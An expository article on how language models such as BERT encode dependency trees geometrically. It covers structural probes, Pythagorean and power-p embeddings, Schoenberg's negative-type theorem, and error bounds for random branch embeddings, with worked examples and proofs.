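# Pythagorean and hyperbolic geometry of trees in neural representations

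## What does it mean for a neural network to represent a tree as geometry?

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. Linguists draw the same sentence as a tree, with words attached below other words. A network represents the tree as geometry if a fixed rule converts the distance between two words' points into the distance between those words in the tree. The best-known evidence that trained networks do something like this comes from a 2019 study of English grammar, which also left a puzzle about which distance to use.

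A neural network might represent a tree in either Euclidean or hyperbolic space. Euclidean space is the flat space of school geometry, and the rule for representing a tree there involves Pythagoras's theorem. Hyperbolic space is curved, and its volume grows exponentially with radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Grammar is the cleanest test case because linguists have already drawn the trees by hand. Concepts also form trees; for example, a terrier is a dog, and a dog is an animal.

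### From a sentence to a table of distances

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, a transformer holds one vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is the token's activation vector. Because the layers mix in information from the surrounding words, "dog" gets different vectors in "the dog chased a cat" and "a cat chased the dog". In BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger.

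The trees come from dependency grammar, which describes a sentence solely through directed relations between pairs of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021, *Speech and Language Processing*). Every word except the root depends on a single head word and is connected to it by a labelled edge. In "the dog chased a cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" depends on it as subject and "cat" as object, and each article depends on its noun. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates sentences in many languages, arranges the verb, nouns and articles in the same way in its example "The dog was chased by the cat".

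Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two words. For the example sentence it comes to this:

| | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Chased" is next to "a" in the sentence but two edges away from it in the tree. It shares an edge with "cat", even though a word separates them. The table determines the whole tree except for the direction of its edges, because the edges are exactly the pairs at distance 1. So a network whose vectors reproduced the distances in the table would also represent the tree, without those directions.

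A network trained only to predict words is never shown trees, so it is not obvious that it would represent them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives a reason it might, using the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one without food, and a model that misses this will predict the next sentence badly. In the tree, "was" is one edge from "chef" and four from "store".

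### The structural probe

A probe is a simple function that researchers fit to a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, to test whether some piece of information is there in an easily readable form. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed one for whole trees. They reasoned that a network has to store much besides grammar in its vectors, so raw distances between activations would mix grammar with everything else. Their probe therefore first applies a linear map, a matrix B, which can shrink or drop the irrelevant dimensions and stretch the useful ones. Write hᵢ and hⱼ for the activation vectors of words i and j. The predicted tree distance is the squared length of the difference between the mapped vectors:

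d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ)

If the vectors have m numbers each, B has m columns and k rows, and the mapped points lie in a space of k dimensions. Fitting B takes a collection of sentences with known trees. For each sentence s of length |s|, one takes the absolute gap between true and predicted distance for every pair of words, adds the gaps up, and divides by |s|², the number of pairs. Training looks for the B that makes the total over all sentences smallest:

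min over B of Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d_T is tree distance. A single B has to serve every sentence. With a fresh matrix for each sentence one could fit almost anything, so a good score on sentences outside the training set is evidence about the network's space as a whole.

Hewitt and Manning recover the tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They cannot just link the pairs at distance 1, because the predicted distances are never whole numbers. Kruskal's algorithm, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses for this step, goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and adds each link unless it would close a loop. Suppose that for "the dog chased a cat", a probe puts "the" and "dog" at 0.7, "a" and "cat" at 0.8, "chased" and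 "cat" at 1.2, "dog" and "chased" at 1.4, and every other pair farther apart. The algorithm adds those four links and gets the correct tree, even though none of the predicted distances is exactly right. If the probe instead put "chased" and "a" at 1.1, the algorithm would add that incorrect link third and then reject the correct link between "chased" and "cat" because it would close a loop.

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that the predicted tree recovers. In the second case it is three out of four, or 75%. UUAS doesn't measure distances beyond the nearest links, so Hewitt and Manning also used a Spearman rank correlation. For each word, they rank the other words by true distance and by predicted distance, then check how well the two orders agree. For "the", the true order is "dog", "chased", "cat", "a". Predicted distances of 0.7, 2.4, 2.5 and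 6.0 would be inaccurate but in the right order, so the correlation would be 1. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations within each sentence length and then across lengths from 5 to 50 words.

Distances between words don't show which end of an edge is the head. To recover this, a second probe predicts each word's depth (the number of edges between it and the root) from the squared length ‖Bh‖² of its own mapped vector. The predicted depth should be near 0 for "chased", near 1 for the nouns and near 2 for the articles.

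### What the 2019 experiment found

Hewitt and Manning took their sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, and converted its parses into dependency trees. They probed both sizes of BERT and also ELMo, a slightly older model whose recurrent layers process words in sequence. They used four baselines that contain information useful to a parser but should not be able to parse. One ignores vectors altogether and links each word to the next in a chain. Another uses ELMo's layer 0, which encodes a word's spelling but not its context. A third replaces each layer-0 vector with an average over the sentence that gives nearby words more weight. The last passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's but with random weights.

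| Source of the distances | UUAS (%) | Rank correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
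| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The chain is a stronger baseline than it looks, since nearly half the edges in this corpus join neighbouring words. The most important comparison, though, is between the random recurrent layer and ELMo's first trained layer, which have the same capacity and give the probe the same supervision. The probe recovers 17 percentage points more of the edges from the trained layer, and the trees it produces from the random one are mostly slight variations on the chain. If the probe were simply learning to parse on top of any vectors that mix in context, it should do about as well on both layers.

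B can also map into surprisingly few dimensions. Hewitt and Manning varied this number, k, and found that parsing accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the original vectors. Accuracy leveled off at about the same k for all three models, which they note as a curiosity but do not explain.

Even in the best case, more than one edge in six is wrong, so the match is approximate. A probe of this kind also shows only that a linear map can read a tree out of the activations, not that the network itself ever reads it. Hewitt acknowledges this in his post, saying that such studies replace the question "does my model learn this?" with the narrower question of whether a given probe can extract it. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) still fit this kind of probe, with k = 64,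 to newer models such as ModernBERT and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and find that accuracy varies widely across grammatical relations.

### Why the square?

Hewitt and Manning's probe matches tree distance to the square of the distance between points, although the distance itself would have been the obvious choice. They report that the square consistently performed better, but they give no scores for the unsquared distance.

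The articles in the example sentence are four edges apart, so their points must lie 4 units apart under the plain rule but only 2 under the squared rule, since 2² = 4. Tree distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third word is never shorter than the direct path. Squared distance can violate it. For three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, while the squared distances of the two shorter steps add up to only 2.

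Taking the square root of every predicted distance leaves their order unchanged, so the minimum spanning tree, the UUAS and the rank correlation all stay the same. The advantage of squared distance must therefore arise in fitting, when the predictions have to match the actual tree distances. Hewitt and Manning suggested that it might come from the gradients of the loss, or from how easily each function can fit the exact values, and left the question for future work. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They used the term Pythagorean embedding for an arrangement of points whose squared distances exactly equal the tree distances.

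### A rival picture: sums of directions

Much interpretability research describes activations without reference to trees. It treats each concept as a direction in the space and an activation as a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with most of the weights at zero. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent far more concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the tradeoff with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength t, reading along either of the other two directions gives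 −t/2, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. When all three are present equally, they cancel, and the result is identical to an empty input. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

The sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, is the standard tool for finding such directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of weights z, and its decoder D rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Training the autoencoder requires no concept labels, whereas training a structural probe requires the correct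 trees.

In one sense, a tree-shaped arrangement of points is trivially a sum of this kind. Call the mapped point of "chased" p, and let u be the step from there to "dog" and v the step from "dog" to "the". Then "the" sits at p + u + v. Similarly, "cat" sits at p + w and "a" at p + w + x. Each step is a branch vector, the difference between a child's point and its parent's, and any set of points can be written this way. But a dictionary also needs directions that recur across words and sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a separate concept for every pairing of a grammatical slot with a word would mean far too many concepts.

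The natural way to save directions would be to use one shared direction for "article", making v equal to x. But then v and x cancel when one subtracts "a" from "the", so the two articles end up as far apart as the two nouns, at a squared distance of 2 where the tree requires 4. The probe's scores cannot show how real networks handle this, because the probe fits only the shape of each sentence's tree. Rotating the mapped space changes the directions of the edges but leaves every distance, and so the loss, unchanged.

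## Why does squared Euclidean distance fit a tree when plain distance does not?

Plain Euclidean distance cannot match the distances in a tree if any node has three or more neighbours. Squared distance can match them for every tree, and there is essentially one way to do it, which is to make each edge a step at right angles to all the others.

### A fork does not fit on a line

Plain distance fits the tree of "the dog chased a cat" because that tree is a chain: "the", "dog", "chased", "cat", "a". If the five words are placed at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a ruler, in that order, the plain distance between every pair equals their tree distance. But adding "yesterday" to the end gives the verb a third dependent, alongside "dog" and "cat", so the tree is no longer a chain.

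Coenen and colleagues show that no arrangement of points in Euclidean space matches the distances in a tree whose root has three children. If the root is "chased" and its children are "dog", "cat" and "yesterday", each child must be 1 from the root and 2 from each of the other children. The route from "dog" to "cat" through "chased" is then 1 + 1 = 2, the same length as the direct route. In Euclidean space, this is possible only if "chased" lies on the straight segment between them, so it must be their midpoint. For the same reason, "chased" must be the midpoint between "dog" and "yesterday". The positions of "dog" and "chased" leave only one possible point for the other end of the segment, so "cat" and "yesterday" must coincide, even though they should be 2 apart.

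Adding dimensions or using unequal edge lengths does not help, because any two of the three dependents would still have to lie on opposite sides of the verb along one line, which is impossible for three points. Chains are therefore the only trees that plain distance can reproduce exactly, although it can approximate others with some distortion. Nowak, Ortiz Marrero and Young (2018), in *On the Structure of Isometrically Embeddable Metric Spaces*, prove more generally that among all connected graphs with edges of length 1, only chains and complete graphs (where an edge joins every pair of nodes) have an exact arrangement.

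### One new direction for each edge

Under the squared rule, two children of the same root only have to be √2 apart. That is the distance between the ends of two unit steps at right angles, and a space with enough dimensions has room for any number of such steps. Coenen and colleagues turn this into a construction for any tree. Put the root at zero, then work down the tree, placing each child at its parent's point plus a new unit vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones:

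f(root) = 0, f(child) = f(parent) + eᵢ

A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so the construction uses n − 1 dimensions, or four for the five-word sentence. The first coordinate corresponds to the edge from "chased" to "dog", the second to the edge from "dog" to "the", the third to the edge from "chased" to "cat", and the fourth to the edge from "cat" to "a".

| Word | Point | Depth |
|---|---|---|
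| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| a | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

Subtracting "a" from "the" gives (1, 1, −1, −1), with squared length 4, and the two articles are four edges apart in the tree. The difference from "cat" to "the" is (1, 1, −1, 0), with squared length 3, and from "cat" to "dog" it is (1, 0, −1, 0), with squared length 2. These squared lengths also equal the tree distances. "Yesterday" would have a fifth coordinate of its own and go at (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

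The construction works because the route between two nodes climbs to their lowest common ancestor (the deepest node that is an ancestor of both, counting each node as its own ancestor) and then descends, so it uses no edge twice. Each edge on the route contributes one unit step, forwards or backwards, and these steps are mutually perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the "Pythagorean embedding" its name, the squared length of the displacement equals the number of steps, which is the tree distance.

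This answers part of the question that Hewitt and Manning left open. Given enough dimensions, ideal activations could bring their probe's loss to zero with the squared rule, whereas with plain distance some loss would remain on every sentence in which a word has three neighbours, however good the network. However, the construction does not show that training leads a network to such activations, or rule out Hewitt and Manning's other suggestion, that the square simply gives better gradients.

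### Every exact embedding has the same right angles

A structural probe fits only distances, so one might hope for a more economical arrangement that gives the same distances with fewer directions. There isn't one. The reason is an identity that holds for any four points a, b, c and d in Euclidean space:

2(b − a)·(d − c) = |a − d|² + |b − c|² − |a − c|² − |b − d|²

Multiplying out the squares on the right confirms it. Now suppose a–b and c–d are two different edges of a tree with a Pythagorean embedding. The left side is then twice the inner product of their branch vectors, and the right side contains only squared distances, which must equal tree distances.

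Remove the edge a–b, and the tree falls into two parts. The edge c–d lies entirely within one of them. Suppose it is the part containing b. Any path from a to c or to d must cross the edge a–b first, so a is exactly one edge farther than b from both c and d:

|a − c|² = |b − c|² + 1 and |a − d|² = |b − d|² + 1

When these are substituted into the identity, the terms on the right cancel. If c–d lies in the part containing a, the same argument works with a and b exchanged. The inner product is zero in both cases, so any two branch vectors in a Pythagorean embedding are orthogonal.

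For the edges "dog"–"the" and "cat"–"a", the tree distances are 3 from "dog" to "a", 3 from "the" to "cat", 2 from "dog" to "cat" and 4 from "the" to "a". The right side is 3 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 0, so the inner product of the two edge vectors is 0. If both edges had the same unit vector, their inner product would be 1.

The result also holds approximately when the distances have small errors. If each of the four squared distances is within ε of its tree distance, the inner product of the two branch vectors has absolute value at most 2ε. For example, if an embedding gets every squared distance right to within 0.05, the inner product of any two branch vectors lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

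Nonzero vectors at right angles to one another are linearly independent, so n − 1 branch vectors need at least n − 1 dimensions, and the construction shows that this many is enough. Squared distance therefore takes four dimensions for the five-word chain, where plain distance took one. A 50-word sentence takes 49, which would still fit in the 64 dimensions at which Hewitt and Manning's probes were close to their best accuracy. The count applies to each sentence separately. Two sentences can use the same four directions for different edges, which matters for any attempt to treat branch vectors as features.

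Leaving some of the nodes out saves only one dimension per node. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic Trees and Euclidean Embeddings*, prove that any n nodes of a tree, adjacent or not, span exactly n − 1 dimensions. They work on evolutionary trees, where biologists usually have data only for the species at the leaves. In one of their examples, a tree has four leaves and two internal branching points. The four leaves form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, while all six nodes need five. No further saving is possible because, if the root is placed at one of the chosen nodes, another chosen node lies at a tip of the subtree that joins them, and the last edge leading to it has a coordinate that is zero for all the other chosen nodes.

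All Pythagorean embeddings of a given tree also have the same shape. Any two of them each have n − 1 orthogonal unit branch vectors, so a rotation, perhaps with a reflection, maps one set onto the other, and a shift then aligns the roots. Coenen and colleagues therefore refer to "the canonical Pythagorean embedding" of a tree.

The choice of root does not change the shape. Layer and Rhodes show that moving the root reflects the coordinates of the edges between the old and new roots, and shifts the points. Replacing each first coordinate t with 1 − t makes "dog" the root of the example. "Dog" moves to zero and "chased" moves to (1, 0, 0, 0). Every distance stays the same, so distances alone cannot show which end of an edge is the head.

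### Inner products and common ancestors

With the root at zero, each node's vector is the sum of the branch vectors on the path down to it. In the inner product of two nodes' vectors, an edge on both paths contributes 1 and every other combination contributes 0. The edges on both paths are exactly those between the root and the lowest common ancestor, so

f(x)·f(y) = depth of the lowest common ancestor of x and y

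For the five-word sentence, the inner products are as follows.

| | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **dog** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **chased** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **cat** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal gives each word's depth, because the lowest common ancestor of a word and itself is the word. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe uses the same relation to estimate depth from squared length. The two nonzero blocks are the two branches below the verb. Words in different branches share only the root as an ancestor, so their vectors are orthogonal.

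Two siblings at depth k have inner product k − 1 and squared length k, so the cosine of the angle between them is (k − 1)/k. At depth 1 they are perpendicular. At depth 10 the cosine is 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction, although the steps from their parent to each of them are still perpendicular. The step from a parent to its child is also perpendicular to the parent's own vector. Their lowest common ancestor is the parent itself, so f(parent)·f(child) = f(parent)·f(parent), and therefore f(parent)·(f(child) − f(parent)) = 0.

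Inner products encode common ancestors only when the root is at zero, because shifting every point by the same vector changes the inner products but not the distances. A distance probe does not fix the root's position, so one has to subtract the root's point from all the others before reading common ancestors from the probe's output.

Layer and Rhodes prove a version that needs no root node. The inner product of any two node-to-node displacements is the length of the stretch that their paths through the tree share, with a minus sign if the paths run along it in opposite directions. Three nodes therefore never form a triangle with an obtuse angle. The paths from any node to two others either share a stretch in the same direction or share nothing, so the inner product of the two displacements is never negative.

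### Powers other than two

Coenen and colleagues define a power-p embedding as a placement of points with

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ᵖ = d(x, y)

An embedding can place nodes that are d edges apart in the tree at a Euclidean distance of d^(1/p). Plain distance equals tree distance when p = 1, and squared distance equals tree distance when p = 2, which is a Pythagorean embedding. Any other p is a possible compromise.

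A star, meaning a root with k children and nothing else, shows what goes wrong below 2. With the root at zero, the children sit at unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ, and each pair must be 2^(1/p) apart. Since ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² = 2 − 2vᵢ·vⱼ, every pair must have the same inner product:

c = 1 − 2^(2/p − 1)

For p below 2, the inner product c is negative, so every two children's vectors must form an obtuse angle. Only a limited number of vectors can do that. The squared length of the sum of k such vectors is k + k(k − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so c must be at least −1/(k − 1). At p = 1.9, c is about −0.037, so at most 27 children fit.

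| Power p | Inner product c | Smallest star that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 leaves |
| 1.5 | −0.260 | 5 leaves |
| 1.9 | −0.037 | 28 leaves |
| 1.99 | −0.0035 | 288 leaves |
| 2 | 0 | none |

The first row repeats the three-children proof. Doust and Weston (2007), in *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, found the exact limit for stars. In terms of p, a star with n leaves has a power-p embedding exactly when 2/p ≤ 1 + log₂(n/(n − 1)). For three leaves, p must be at least about 1.26. At that value the three branches lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. As p rises to 2, the angles between them shrink to 90 degrees, like those between the edges at the corner of a cube.

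So 2 is the smallest power that works for all trees, but Doust and Weston prove that every finite tree also embeds at some powers below 2. They give a guaranteed margin that depends only on the number of nodes. A star needs 28 leaves to rule out a power of 1.9, and no ordinary sentence has a verb with 28 dependents, so stars alone are a weak argument against that power for English grammar.

As a tree grows, the lowest power that works for it can approach 2, even when no node has many neighbours. *Comparing the generalized roundness of metric spaces* (Levy-Moore, Nichols and Weston, 2016) studies infinite trees that embed at power 2 but at no lower power. Caffarelli and colleagues had already identified several classes of them, including trees that keep splitting in two and comb-shaped trees. Finite pieces of such trees must need powers closer and closer to 2 as they grow, so 2 is the lowest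 power that works for every tree. Power 1 fails for nearly any real sentence, but because sentences are short and their parses are small trees, a network that had to handle only 20-word parses could in principle use a power slightly below 2.

Coenen and colleagues cite a result by the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg that a space with a power-p embedding also has one for every larger power, so trees also have one for every power above 2. They know of no simple description of the geometry above 2, and the four-point identity at p = 3 shows why it is more complicated. Along a chain, two successive steps have an inner product of about −0.21. The inner product is about −0.05 with one edge between the steps and about −0.03 with two. Each new branch vector therefore has to make a particular angle with every earlier one, and the angle depends on how far apart the edges are. At p = 2 all of these inner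 products are zero, so adding a word only takes a step perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

### Unequal edges and the L1 metric

The edges need not have length 1. Layer and Rhodes give each edge a positive length w, which in an evolutionary tree might represent elapsed time, and define tree distance as the total length along the path. The construction then uses a step of length √w for that edge, so the squared length of the step is w. The proof of orthogonality is the same, except that w cancels instead of 1. A network could therefore make subject edges longer than article edges and still have an exact Pythagorean embedding of a weighted tree, as long as the steps for different edges stay orthogonal.

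The coordinates in the construction also reproduce tree distance under the L1 metric, or city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares. When every coordinate is 0 or 1, each difference is 0, 1 or −1, so its absolute value equals its square. For example, the L1 distance between "the" at (1, 1, 0, 0) and "a" at (0, 0, 1, 1) is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is their tree distance. If the edges have unequal lengths, an edge of length w must change its coordinate by w instead of √w.

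This second match depends on the edges lining up with the coordinate axes. The vector (1, 1) has L1 length 2, but rotating it by 45 degrees can give (√2, 0), whose L1 length is about 1.41. Rotations leave a structural probe's loss unchanged, so fitting the probe does not favor lining up the edges with the axes.

The L1 metric doesn't require right angles either. If a root is at the origin and its children are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), every pair of children is at an L1 distance of 2, as the tree requires, in only two dimensions. The branches to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, as do those to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every edge therefore needs its own orthogonal direction when squared Euclidean distance must match tree distance, but not in all exact tree embeddings.

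### Schoenberg's theorem

These facts about trees are a special case of a theorem that Schoenberg proved in the 1930s about metric spaces, which are sets of points with distances that obey the triangle inequality. A metric space has negative type if, whenever we colour n points red and n points blue, with repeats allowed, the distances between points of different colours add up to at least as much as the distances between points of the same colour. Schoenberg showed that a space has negative type exactly when its points can be placed in a Hilbert space, meaning a Euclidean space with possibly infinitely many dimensions, so that squared distance equals the original distance. Lyons (2013) sketches two short proofs in *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces*.

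Trees pass this test, as we can show one edge at a time. Removing an edge splits the tree in two. Suppose one side holds r red points and b blue ones, so the other holds n − r red and n − b blue. The edge lies on the path between r(n − b) + b(n − r) pairs of different colours and r(n − r) + b(n − b) pairs of the same colour. The first number exceeds the second by (r − b)², which is never negative. Summing over all edges gives the inequality for the whole tree.

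For the verb with three dependents, three red points go on "chased" and one blue point goes on each dependent. The nine pairs of different colours have a total distance of 9. The same-colour pairs total only 6, from three pairs of dependents at distance 2, so tree distance passes. Plain distance equals tree distance exactly when squared distance equals the square of tree distance, so the plain rule requires the square of tree distance to have negative type. With squared tree distances, the different-colour pairs still total 9 but the same-colour pairs total 12, so the plain rule fails. Nowak and colleagues use the same configuration, written as weights of −3, 1, 1 and 1, in their proof about chains and complete graphs.

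One of the proofs that Lyons sketches also gives a recipe for building the embedding. Choose a base point o, and for each pair of points compute

½[d(x, o) + d(y, o) − d(x, y)]

The next step is to find vectors whose inner products are these numbers. For a tree with its root at o, the formula gives the depth of the lowest common ancestor, which for "the" and "dog" is (2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1. The recipe therefore reproduces the table of inner products above without prior knowledge of the tree's edges.

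In the colouring test, a finite tree gives equal totals only if r = b on both sides of every edge, which happens only when the red and blue points occupy the same nodes in the same numbers. Hjorth, Lisonek and colleagues (1998) proved in *Finite metric spaces of strictly negative type* that all finite trees have this stronger property, called strict negative type. It generalises the dimension count, because a set of n points has strict negative type exactly when its embedding spans the full n − 1 dimensions. This follows from a theorem in *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces*, applied to the square root of tree distance.

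Trees are not the only graphs of negative type. Four nodes in a ring have an exact squared-distance embedding as the corners of a unit square, where neighbours are at squared distance 1 and opposite corners are at squared distance 2. Opposite sides of the square are parallel, so the four edges use only two directions. No two edges of a tree can share a direction in an exact squared-distance embedding, so reusing directions requires a graph with a loop.

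Coenen and colleagues note that Maehara's *Euclidean embeddings of finite metric spaces* (2013) had already published independent versions of both the construction and the failure below power 2. Biologists reached the square root separately. In 2011, de Vienne and colleagues observed that taking square roots of the distances on an evolutionary tree makes them Euclidean, and they argued for it from a model in which a trait drifts at random along each branch. Layer and Rhodes found a gap in that argument and replaced it with the direct construction. In the drift model, the covariance between two species' traits is proportional to the length of history they share from the root, so it also follows the common-ancestor formula.

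## How well do random branch vectors encode a tree, and how many dimensions do they need?

An exact Pythagorean embedding requires each new edge to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so every direction already in use must be tracked. Choosing directions at random avoids this tracking, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The resulting distances are only approximate.

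Coenen and colleagues call the result a random branch embedding. Put the root at zero, then place each child at its parent's point plus a fresh random vector g. The d coordinates of g are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d:

f(root) = 0, f(child) = f(parent) + g, g ~ N(0, I/d)

Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so a branch vector has an expected squared length of 1, as in the exact construction. The cosine of the angle between two branch vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The angle typically differs from 90 degrees by about 7 degrees in 64 dimensions and by about 2 degrees in 1,024. Distances are exact only when the branches are orthogonal, and the probability that two random branches are exactly orthogonal is zero, however large d is.

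### The size of the error

Take two nodes m edges apart. The displacement between them is a sum of m branch vectors, with a minus sign for every edge the path climbs. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution after a change of sign, and the path uses no edge twice, so the m terms are independent and their variances add up. Each coordinate of the displacement is therefore Gaussian with variance m/d, and

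‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = (m/d) · χ²_d

Here χ²_d is a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussians. It has mean d and variance 2d, so the squared distance has mean m, the tree distance, and standard deviation (m/d)√(2d) = m√(2/d).

The table shows this error for d = 64, where Hewitt and Manning's probes were already close to their best accuracy, and for d = 1,024, the full width of BERT-large. The last column gives the number of dimensions at which the standard deviation falls to half an edge.

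| Tree distance m | Error at d = 64 | Error at d = 1,024 | Dimensions for an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 128 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 800 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 0.88 | 3,200 |

The relative error is the same at every distance, about 18% in 64 dimensions and 4.4% in 1,024. The absolute error grows in proportion to m, so it is largest for long paths. Errors on different pairs are also correlated. If the branch from "chased" to "cat" is too long, every distance across that edge tends to be too large.

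The error arises because the branches don't have length exactly 1 and aren't exactly perpendicular. Of the variance 2m²/d, the lengths contribute 2m/d and the angles contribute 2m(m − 1)/d, which is three quarters of the total when m = 4. Coenen and colleagues also describe a version with random branches of length exactly 1, which removes the length term. This makes single edges exact but improves long paths only slightly.

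Theorem 3 in their appendix gives a different standard deviation, √(m/2k). This does not follow from their derivation, which uses the same Gaussian displacement with variance m/d per coordinate and so leads to m√(2/d). If k stands for the dimension, the theorem's formula is roughly the standard deviation of the distance itself, not its square. Taking the square root divides a small error in a squared distance near m by 2√m, and m√(2/d) divided by 2√m is √(m/2d). For two words four edges apart in 64 dimensions, the theorem's formula gives 0.18, whereas the squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.71.

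### Exact distances, accurate distances and correct edges

The number of dimensions a tree needs depends on what we want to recover from the points. A tree with n nodes needs n − 1 dimensions for the squared distances between points to equal the tree distances exactly.

A weaker aim is to get squared distances to within half an edge, so that rounding to the nearest whole number gives the tree distance. Keeping the standard deviation, m√(2/d), below ½ requires d > 8m². With 8m² dimensions, rounding works only about two times in three, because that is how often a squared distance lies within one standard deviation of its mean. Fitting two standard deviations into half an edge takes 32m² dimensions. Both figures depend on the path length m but not on the number of nodes.

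Recovering which nodes are joined is much easier. Joined nodes have squared distances near 1 and all other pairs have squared distances near 2 or more, so the task is mainly to distinguish 1 from 2, and the relative gap between them is the same however large the tree is. More nodes mean more pairs that could be misclassified, but the number of dimensions has to grow only with log n to compensate.

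To prove this, declare two nodes joined if their squared distance is below t = 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. The proof needs a tail bound, meaning a limit on how often χ²_d/d strays far from 1. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(sχ²_d), whose mean is (1 − 2s)^(−d/2), and choosing the best s gives, for x > 1,

P(χ²_d/d ≥ x) ≤ exp(−(d/2)(x − 1 − ln x))

For x < 1, the same expression bounds the probability that χ²_d/d ≤ x. An edge is misclassified if χ²_d/d is at least t. A pair at tree distance m ≥ 2 is misclassified if χ²_d/d is below t/m, which is at most t/2. Setting t = 2 ln 2 makes the exponents at x = t ≈ 1.386 and x = t/2 ≈ 0.693 equal, so each pair is misclassified with probability at most e^(−0.0298d).

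The chance that at least one pair fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances. This is the union bound, and it holds even though the errors are correlated. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so

P(any pair is wrong) < (n²/2) · e^(−0.0298d)

The right side is at most ½ once d reaches about 67 ln n. Doubling the number of nodes adds only about 47 dimensions.

The minimum spanning tree behind the UUAS score is more forgiving than a fixed threshold. It is correct as long as each unjoined pair is farther apart than every edge on the path between them, so it does not matter if edges in distant parts of the tree have different lengths. Suppose a path has m edges, and let e be one of its branch vectors and g the sum of the others. The pair looks closer than that edge only if ‖g‖² + 2e·g ≤ 0, so e must have a component of at least ‖g‖/2 pointing against g. The component of e along any fixed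 direction is Gaussian with variance 1/d. For a given g this has probability at most ½exp(−d‖g‖²/8), and averaging over g gives

½ · (1 + (m − 1)/4)^(−d/2)

Pairs at distance 2 dominate the failure probability. Each is compared with two edges, so it fails with probability at most 1.25^(−d/2), or about e^(−0.11d). This exponent is almost four times the one for the fixed threshold.

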